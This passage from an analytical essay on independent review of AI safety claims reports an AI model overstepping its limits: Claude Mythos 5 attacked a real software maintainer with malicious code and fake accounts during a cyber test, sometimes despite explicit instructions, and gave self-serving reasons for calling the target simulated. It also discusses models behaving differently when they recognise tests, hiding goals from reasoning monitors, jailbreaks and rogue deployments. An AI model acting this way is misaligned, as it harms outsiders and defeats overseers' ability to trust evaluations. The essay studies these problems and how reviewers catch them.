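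Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found serious misalignment. The exercise mainly added a comparison between the companies' models, which a developer's report on its own models can't provide. On Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most dimensions, according to a summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. This result is more credible because it favoured a competitor. Anthropic also found that OpenAI's other three models were more willing to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) mentions detailed instructions for making drugs as one example.

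VentureBeat reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both found reasoning models, including Claude 4, resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. General chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. But ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* notes that reasoning was not always an advantage in tests for scheming. A reviewer who had tested only for jailbreaks might have concluded that reasoning makes models safer in general.

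The companies relaxed some safety filters and used artificial situations to learn what the models were inclined to do, so the exercise could not show how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use. Anthropic's team described the science of such tests as "far from mature".

The design also changed the reviewer and the test at the same time. If Anthropic finds a fault in GPT-4.1 that OpenAI had not reported, Anthropic's test may be better at exposing the fault, or OpenAI may have seen the same behaviour and judged it acceptable. To tell these explanations apart, both companies would have to run both sets of tests on the same models and grade each other's transcripts. A developer's models may also do well on its own tests because it has already fixed the problems those tests revealed, although any such advantage was not enough to put Claude Opus 4 ahead of o3.

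In a later exercise, in the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations designed to provoke harmful behaviour in its own models and those of five other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. This gave the other five a second opinion but gave Anthropic none, because it was already the first reviewer of its own models.

### Two investigations of one incident

AISI's incident led to two detailed investigations of the same events. AISI had run seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks, with real internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's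 43 runs as affected. In the worst run, the model tried to add malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on October 23. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation, starting just before the attack. The researchers gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, it attacked in every replay. When asked directly, though, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

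Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether other models would attack outsiders. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to complete an attack and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
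| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had an attack rate of zero, but the two results mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack where success looked easier. A test that recorded only the rate would score the two models the same.

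AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved much better. AISI (2026) calls Anthropic's analysis independent, and the two organisations used different methods. But they studied the same incident and discussed their findings as they worked. AISI ran its simulations with its own version of Petri, the auditing tool Anthropic had released. Claude Opus 5, which was also one of the models under test, played the auditor in the 100 scenarios.

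These shared parts matter more for the conclusion that newer models have improved than for the conclusion that Mythos 5 is the worst. Anthropic would welcome the finding of improvement, and the evidence for it comes largely from simulations. Anthropic had no commercial reason to find its own model the worst, and that finding does not depend on the simulations because Mythos 5 had already misbehaved on the real internet.

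The organisations differed on why the newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. These explanations are compatible, and each reflects the information available to the investigator. Anthropic knows how it trained the models, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues lacked that information but had measured how often the models suspected a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

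Other tests also suggest that the size of the improvement is uncertain. The attack rate in AISI's 100 scenarios fell 200-fold from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports an Anthropic assessment in which severely harmful actions fell less than threefold, from roughly 80 to about 30 per cent of simulated runs. When AISI replayed the original incident, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 both attacked frequently, and only Opus 5.5 never did. Newer models did better across these tests, but someone who had seen only the results from the 100 scenarios would think the problem was almost solved in Mythos 5.1.

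A newer model may attack less often than Mythos 5 because of its training or because it recognizes that it is being tested. An investigator would have to vary how strongly the model suspects a test while keeping the task the same to tell which explanation is right. If the model's attack rate rises towards that of Mythos 5 as its suspicion falls, recognition explains the improvement. If the rate stays low, training is the better explanation. Both could also contribute.

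AISI's figures limit how much of the improvement can be explained by test recognition. Suppose that Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did, in 60 per cent of runs. It would have to suspect a test in 99.5 per cent of runs to bring its overall rate down to 0.3 per cent. If it actually suspects a test in well below that share of runs, recognition alone can't account for the improvement in those scenarios.

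Measuring that share is difficult, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Mythos 5 rarely raised the possibility while working, but when AISI asked afterwards, it identified the exercise as at least partly an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. Its statements about what was real are also unreliable. AISI found that it often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, and that all the clearly bad reasons supported the conclusion that let it carry on.

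AISI is giving METR the transcripts and the access it needs to do a third review. Rereading the transcripts could correct mistakes in how the two investigations interpreted them. It would probably not establish why the newer models improved, because the original transcripts show only how the older models behaved.

### When a model recognises the test

If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of an evaluation, it can wrongly pass two test suites that share no questions, tools or staff. Reviewers therefore can't remove this shared cause of error just by writing separate tests.

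In an invented example, 30 per cent of the models that would misbehave in ordinary use recognise every test and behave well in all of them. If each of two test suites independently misses 10 per cent of the other 70 per cent, the second suite finds 17 per cent of the models the first missed. Further suites would find very few more, as happens whenever all suites miss the same models.

Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may do things that it would not do to real people. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 per cent for the other models. Its 32 per cent attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays of the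 incident for this reason.

Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that its surroundings are simulated. The incident supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5 called its target simulated while attacking a real person. In earlier incidents at Anthropic, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that misbehaves when it believes it is in a test can therefore cause harm outside one if that belief is wrong.

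Models appear to be recognising tests more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's own audits on how often awareness of being tested shaped a choice the model made. This happened in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

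That objection shows why a second reviewer most needs to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. How often the model recognises tests limits the shared error, but the size of the error depends on that change in behaviour. A model might recognise every test and behave exactly as it would elsewhere, in which case recognition causes no errors. Another might recognise few tests but conceal its worst behaviour in each of them.

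In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. AISI found no spontaneous attempts by Claude Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed their behaviour. Readers should therefore not count favourable results from both organisations as two independent passes.

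More realistic tests should help. AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that imitates a coding assistant at work inside an AI company. Reviewers can also use records of what models do in ordinary use, which don't depend on a test being convincing. The problem can still arise there, since some models' outputs describe real use as a simulation.

### Checking against an outside standard

Two reviewers may also lack the same information about the right answer. Zietsman argues that when one model writes a program and another reviews it with no other information, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. A reviewer from a different developer is likely to miss somewhat different errors, but it would still lack a description of what the program was meant to do. Zietsman therefore proposes that developers start with an executable specification, a set of required behaviours that a computer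 can check automatically. AI reviewers would then look only for problems that the specification can't capture.

Zietsman tested the idea in three small experiments, each with five planted bugs. In the first, Claude caught all five textbook bugs in every review without a specification. An outside standard adds little when the code itself shows that something is wrong. The bugs in the second experiment broke conventions of particular professions, such as insurance and aviation. At first, comments in the programs stated those conventions and so acted as a specification. After Zietsman removed the comments, Claude began to miss bugs, including the interest-rate one.

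The third experiment used four reviewers: Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and Amazon Q. One program swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap in all five of its reviews, and the others never did. Claude stated that the swapped figures were the official ones. None of the 20 reviews, five per reviewer, caught a violation of a medical coding rule. Claude and Codex come from different developers, yet they missed the same two bugs and caught the same three. Adding Codex as a second reviewer after Claude would have caught no more bugs, while adding Gemini would have caught one of the two that Claude missed.

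The executable specifications caught every bug, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. A specification for a real program would miss cases its author had not thought of. Zietsman acknowledges this limitation. Zietsman also acknowledges that two of the four reviewers were built on Anthropic models and that the experiments are too small for statistical conclusions. The experiments do show that a varied panel can be unanimous and wrong because none of its reviewers has information about the rule.

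Littlewood and Wright's model shows that if a specification is wrong, every reviewer who checks against it inherits the mistake, however different their methods. But people can read and correct a written specification, which is much harder to do with a gap in what several models have learned.

Such a standard is harder to write for an AI system's behaviour than for a calculation of fuel reserves. For example, XenoSpectrum reports that some challenges in AISI's exercise had faulty instructions, which put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route. A reviewer who checked the transcripts against the written instructions would count seven violations, while one who checked them against the intended solution might count seven reasonable attempts. Adding reviewers would not resolve that disagreement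 until AISI decided which standard applied.

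## Who appoints, pays and houses the second reviewer

Whether reviewers report a fault they have found can depend on who chose them, who pays them, and whose office they work in. It also depends on the job, because people who review AI companies are not all answering the same question.

| Role | Question | What the reviewer may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Does the developer's argument support its conclusion? | Risks outside the argument |
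| Assessor | How large is the risk? | Details that only the developer's staff know |
| Compliance auditor | Did the developer follow its rules? | Dangers that the rules don't cover |
| Embedded observer | What is going on inside the company? | Habits that everyone there has come to accept |

An endorsement means something different in each role. A compliance auditor can truthfully pass a company whose rules are too weak, and a critic can reject the argument for a model that is safe. METR once had to correct people who called it an auditor, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. The post describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and explains that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

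One reviewer can also hold several roles. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies take in outside evaluators who would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version of the sabotage report it later wrote for Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR both reviewed the argument.

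| | Stress-Testing team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Anthropic | A non-profit with no financial relationship with Anthropic |
| Evidence | Everything the authors had | The unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, other internal material, and answers from staff |
| Work | Checked the facts and reanalysed many of the results | Rated each main claim, questioned staff and judged the redactions |
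| Verdict | Agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the framing | Agreed with the conclusion but raised three significant and nine minor issues |

The description of the internal team's work comes from *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an account by one of the people behind the report. METR's objections appear in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not plan anything complicated without writing out its reasoning, where a monitor could read it. METR replied that hiding a bad goal might not be complicated, because training could teach the model never to mention the goal. For the same reason, METR thought the model might recognise a test without writing that it had. METR's other significant objection was that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage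 safety research or poison training data.

METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and one of the questions led to a correction. Anthropic initially answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing suspicious thoughts may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The internal reviewers had the same information as the people who wrote the report, but the correction came only after an outsider asked. People who work on a system every day may not think to check an assumption that everyone around them shares, but METR could not take it for granted and had to ask for written confirmation.

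METR also tried to find out whether Anthropic's answers were honest. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, managed to interview only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* praises this as a good way to address the worry that developers lie about their safety testing. The method is good, but if one in five relevant employees knew that an answer was false and would say so, a single interview would miss the falsehood 80 per cent of the time. Ten interviews would miss it about 11 per cent of the time. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

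The published list of issues understates what METR contributed. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and Anthropic dealt with many of them before publication. Bowman and colleagues say the drafting process and both review teams led to substantial changes in their account of the threats and supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models.

The exercise provides little evidence about whether an employee is more reluctant to object than an outsider. Both reviewers accepted the conclusion, and a different verdict would have done Anthropic little harm. Anthropic (2025) explained that Opus 4 had not reached the capability level at which company policy would require such a report. A reviewer's independence is easier to judge when an objection would delay a product.

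### METR's assessment of four companies

METR acted as an assessor in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, choosing the question itself rather than criticising an argument it was given. It asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, and concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

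A critic of one company's report could not easily have reached that conclusion. METR could look for the same weakness at four companies, and no company had decided in advance which risks the assessment would cover.

METR also had more control over the publication of the *Frontier Risk Report* than over that of the 2025 review. In the 2025 review, Anthropic checked METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, but made no changes. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, the companies had no right to approve the public text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

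The companies kept other kinds of influence. They could redact or anonymise their private information, and METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a customer or regulator would not learn which one was the most exposed. Any company could leave without explanation before it approved the use of its information. Under an arrangement like this, readers can't tell whether a company other than the four known participants left after seeing an unfavourable private draft.

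### How pay and selection change what readers learn

In the running example of 1,000 AI systems, the first reviewer passes 830, of which 20 have a serious fault. Suppose the second reviewer detects all 20 and never raises a false alarm, but reports only 60 per cent of what it finds because it wants the developer to hire it again. It then passes 818 systems, of which 8 are faulty. An honest reviewer that detects only 60 per cent of the faults would produce the same figures. Better tests would improve only the honest reviewer's results.

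Reviewers also withhold findings less randomly than they miss them. A reviewer with weak tests misses whatever is hard to detect, whereas one who fears losing a client is most likely to leave out whatever would hurt the client most. Two reviewers who depend on the same developer may therefore withhold the same findings.

The developer can also bias the result without influencing any reviewer, by choosing which review the public sees. Suppose it commissions three confidential reviews, each of which independently misses 20 per cent of faults and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of sound systems. If it publishes one favourable review whenever it gets any, a faulty system will get an endorsement 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³), not 20 per cent. For a system that the first reviewer has passed, an endorsement from a single reviewer lowers the chance of a fault from 2.4 to 0.55 per cent. An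 endorsement selected from the three reviews lowers it only to 1.2 per cent, even though all three reviewers were honest. A developer who hires only the most lenient of several honest reviewers gets a similar benefit for less money.

A company that is barred from paying a reviewer can still reward it in other ways. Bak-Coleman criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's standard because it can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. An evaluator needs access to the next model to stay in business, even if it never accepts a fee. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

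### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing these incentives works comes from a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Regulations there required certain plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and sent the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

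The researchers assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system that chose their auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians back-checked the auditors' work by repeating a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by these back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Poor equipment or careless work would have produced errors on both sides of the limit, so the pattern suggests that the auditors knew what result their clients needed.

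Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so a difference in skill does not explain the result. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

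Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool or the back-checks. That matters for AI, where some of these would be much easier to copy than others. A central pool needs only money and an administrator, but random assignment needs a good supply of qualified reviewers, and few organisations can currently evaluate the most capable models.

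A second team could back-check some of the work by rerunning a random sample of an evaluator's tests or rereading a sample of the transcripts it had cleared. But nobody can measure whether the risk of sabotage is "very low" the way a technician can return to a chimney and measure the soot again. Back-checks would therefore make it harder to misreport test results but would leave reviewers considerable freedom to interpret them.

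### METR's team inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. It withholds a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because METR also works with competitors, and a leak would do more harm than the information would usually do good. Staff can still share it, with explicit approval, if it matters to the risk.

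Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what the evaluator sees, and the evaluator can publish only what Anthropic approves. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can demand redactions in certain categories. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which combines employee-like access with the middle tier's publication rights. Anthropic hopes to have several evaluators at this level eventually.

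Anthropic makes the final decision on whether information falls into a category that it may redact. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assurance that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Anthropic has given up the veto it held over METR's reviews under earlier terms.

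The six work apart from the rest of METR, including researchers who have other projects with Anthropic. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents most of METR from checking how the team interpreted what it saw. If the six share a mistaken view with the staff around them, few people outside the building will have the evidence to correct it.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work. 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

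Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Stanciuc notes that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture would therefore have a commercial interest in Claude's success even if a pooled fund paid for the evaluation.

### Gyges's objection and the case for closeness

Gyges responded to Amodei's proposal a month before Anthropic published these terms. Gyges's main objection is that METR could not meet the standard of independence that the law sets for accountants. Gyges notes that METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.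 Gyges argues that if the same standard applied to the METR employees who deal with Anthropic, METR would probably have to recuse itself.

Gyges also questions METR's financial independence. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which could be worth millions of dollars. Some of its money is also indirectly linked to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, once funded the organisation METR separated from. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, and he and three others wrote the 2025 sabotage report that METR reviewed.

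None of this shows that METR changed a verdict, and Gyges praises its professionalism and candour. But rules on conflicts of interest don't require such proof, because outsiders can rarely obtain it and can't see the objections a reviewer decided not to pursue.

METR's record is mixed evidence. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, and in one case found that the argument did not support the conclusion. But in every review of an Anthropic risk report described so far, METR accepted the company's overall risk rating. An honest reviewer of low-risk models would have this record, but so would a reviewer who criticised the arguments freely and avoided the most damaging verdict. A future model with a more serious fault would be a better test.

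Amodei and Anthropic compare the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The access is comparable, since an examiner and a METR employee both see things that never appear in a published report. But the comparison fails on how reviewers are appointed, as Gyges argues, because the government sends the examiner and a bank can't refuse. Anthropic chose METR and let it in voluntarily.

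A close relationship with the company does help a reviewer learn more. SecureBio, which studies biological threats, reviewed the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio received 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. A reviewer with no relationship with the company would probably not have got those answers. Similarly, in the 2025 review, METR learned about the pressure on the model's reasoning because Anthropic was willing to look into METR's question.

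An embedded reviewer's extra knowledge can make up for some unreported findings. If a distant reviewer detects half of the faults that a developer missed and reports all of them, readers learn of 50 per cent of the missed faults. If an embedded reviewer detects 90 per cent and reports 70 per cent of those, readers learn of 63 per cent. At these detection rates, readers learn of more faults from the embedded reviewer as long as it reports more than about 56 per cent of what it finds. However, this calculation counts all faults equally, and the ones that an embedded reviewer does not report may be the worst.

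Using both kinds of reviewer would be better than choosing one. The embedded team could find what only insiders can see, and an organisation with no personal or financial ties to the company could check a sample of its work. As a cheaper first step, Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. People other than Anthropic's critics also distrust evaluators. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. A public review of conflicts could cover those ties as well.

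### The White House accord and the EU Code

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording covers a compliance auditor, a critic and an embedded observer, so two companies could keep the pledge with very different kinds of review.

According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies promised to hire an auditor by December 31: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before either side knows the minimum standards an auditor could check them against. If each company hires its own auditor, the accord will repeat the arrangement that failed in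 Gujarat, unless the standards or a later rule change who selects and pays the auditors.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, is more specific about when a developer needs outside evaluators. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified.

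The Code ties outside review to particular models, while the accord sets a deadline for hiring an auditor. Under both, the developer chooses the reviewer. The Code's exception for developers who search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one may matter while such evaluators are scarce, and it gives companies little reason to help new ones get started.

### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing the label "independent" with three grades, each from 0 to 3. They designed the scheme for audits of AI agents, in which the auditor may itself be an AI.

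| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different version of the model, some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | Different model, vendor and tools | Signed records that nobody can later alter undetected |
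| 3 | An outsider whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records protected against fabrication from the start |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three because, Ghanem and Al-Bander reason, someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to defeat only one protection. A regulator's auditor is little use if it runs the same model as the system under audit and reads that system's account of itself.

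To see what the grades imply, they calculated the chance that an audit surfaces and reports a fault that the audited system missed:

chance = P(report a fault once caught) × P(catch it) × (1 if the records could reveal it, otherwise 0)

In the model, the chance of reporting is 0, 60, 90 and 100 per cent for the four grades of control. The chance of catching a fault is 9.9, 29.0, 50.9 and 85.9 per cent for the four grades of technology, except for faults that a mechanical check settles. All these values are assumed or derived from assumptions. The model leaves out false alarms and anything that human auditors find for themselves.

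Ghanem and Al-Bander considered four types of fault, including an operator who rewrites the logs and a hidden instruction that makes an agent suppress a warning. The table gives the modelled result for whichever type the audit handles worst.

| Audit | Grades (control, technology, evidence) | Lowest | Worst-case chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
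| Outside firm, same model, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team, different technology, protected records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, middle grade throughout | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, different technology, protected records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

In this model, an internal team with good technology and records does far better than an outside firm that uses the audited system's own model, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the highest technology grade is assumed to achieve less, the internal team's figure falls from 51.6 to 30.6 per cent.

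The lowest-grade rule correctly prevents an excellent score from making up for a fatal weakness elsewhere in the audit. The formula multiplies three numbers that can't exceed 1, so the result can't be higher than the smallest of them. Averaging the grades hides such weaknesses. Ghanem and Al-Bander found that the average overstated the modelled protection in 92 per cent of the 64 combinations, compared with 27 per cent for the lowest grade.

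But the rule of taking the lowest grade is too crude to serve as a pass mark. The internal team with protected records gets a lower overall grade than the outside firm with middle grades, although it catches more. The regulator's auditor who relies on the provider's logs gets a higher grade than the outside firm that uses the same model, yet misses some types of fault entirely. This happens because the rule treats a 1 for control and a 1 for evidence as equal, although their effects are very different. Multiplying the grades overstated protection in 16 per cent of cases, even less often than taking the lowest, but understated it more often. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that auditors publish all three grades, and describe their suggested minimums as provisional.

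The Gujarat trial casts doubt on one of the model's most important assumptions, that an outside firm paid by the audited organisation has a 90 per cent chance of reporting what it catches. Gujarat auditors paid this way reported violations at 7 per cent of plants when 59 per cent had them, or roughly one violation in eight. If AI auditors were equally reluctant, the best outside firm in the table would fall from 77.3 per cent to about 10 per cent. Firms with a reputation to protect may well be more forthcoming. Still, the ranking of pay below shared technology depends on the 90 per cent figure, which nobody has measured for AI audits and which the one field trial suggests could be far too high.

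The scheme also has no exact place for METR's team at Anthropic. Anthropic chose METR, which fits grade 2 for control, but others pay METR, which fits grade 3. The grade for technology would depend on whether the team reads the files itself or has Claude do it. For evidence, the team mostly has records that Anthropic controls, which would limit it to grade 1 overall. Anthropic's internal reviewers would also get at most grade 1, since they work for the company and use the same records. With equal technology, though, the model's figures imply that an outside team would report at least 50% more of the faults that those records reveal. Neither team would find an entry that someone at the company had rewritten without a trace.

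## Adversarial and constructive review

An adversarial reviewer's job is to build the strongest case against an AI system or the argument for its safety, and it succeeds by finding something wrong. A constructive reviewer helps improve both the system and the safety argument, and succeeds when the developer fixes the faults. The stance depends on what the reviewer is asked and rewarded to do, so a red team hired to break a model's safeguards is adversarial even if it is polite to the developer.

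### How stance shifts misses and false alarms

A reviewer's stance affects how much evidence they want before objecting. A reviewer rewarded for finding faults will report slight suspicions, while one who has to keep working with the developer may wait until they are nearly sure. A reviewer who fears losing a client may wait even longer.

In the running example, the first reviewer passes 830 systems, 20 of them faulty. The table compares three possible second reviewers whose errors are independent of the first reviewer's. The three distinguish faulty systems from sound ones equally well and differ only in how readily they object. The figures come from the standard signal-detection model, in which a reviewer's suspicion is normally distributed and averages 2.12 standard deviations higher for faulty systems than for sound ones.

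| The second reviewer objects | Faulty systems flagged, of 20 | Sound systems flagged, of 810 | Chance of a fault if flagged | Chance of a fault if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when nearly sure | 10 | 14 | 42% | 1.2% |
| On moderate suspicion | 16 | 81 | 16.5% | 0.55% |
| On slight suspicion | 19 | 259 | 6.8% | 0.18% |

An objection means most when it comes from a reluctant reviewer, and an endorsement means most when it comes from an eager critic.

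If a reviewer objects to every system, the objection adds no information because it is equally likely whether or not there is a fault, so the chance of a fault stays at 2.4 per cent. The reviewer's reasons can still be informative. Suppose the reviewer can support the objection with a repeatable demonstration for 12 of the 20 faulty systems and for 40 of the 810 sound ones, where the behaviour later proves harmless. A demonstration then raises the chance of a fault to 23 per cent, and the lack of one lowers it to 1 per cent. It therefore makes sense for anyone who hires such a reviewer to ignore the verdict and judge the best argument.

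### Assigned and sincere opposition in human groups

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against a plan regardless of their own opinion. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, groups performed better with this technique than with unchallenged expert advice. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies reached the same conclusion. These comparisons show that assigned criticism is better than none, but not whether it is as good as criticism from someone who believes it.

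The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with assigned devil's advocates in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case with group members whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two members agreed with the participant that the award should be low, and in some groups another member argued for a high one. Participants learned either that this dissenter was sincere or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases, but participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view.

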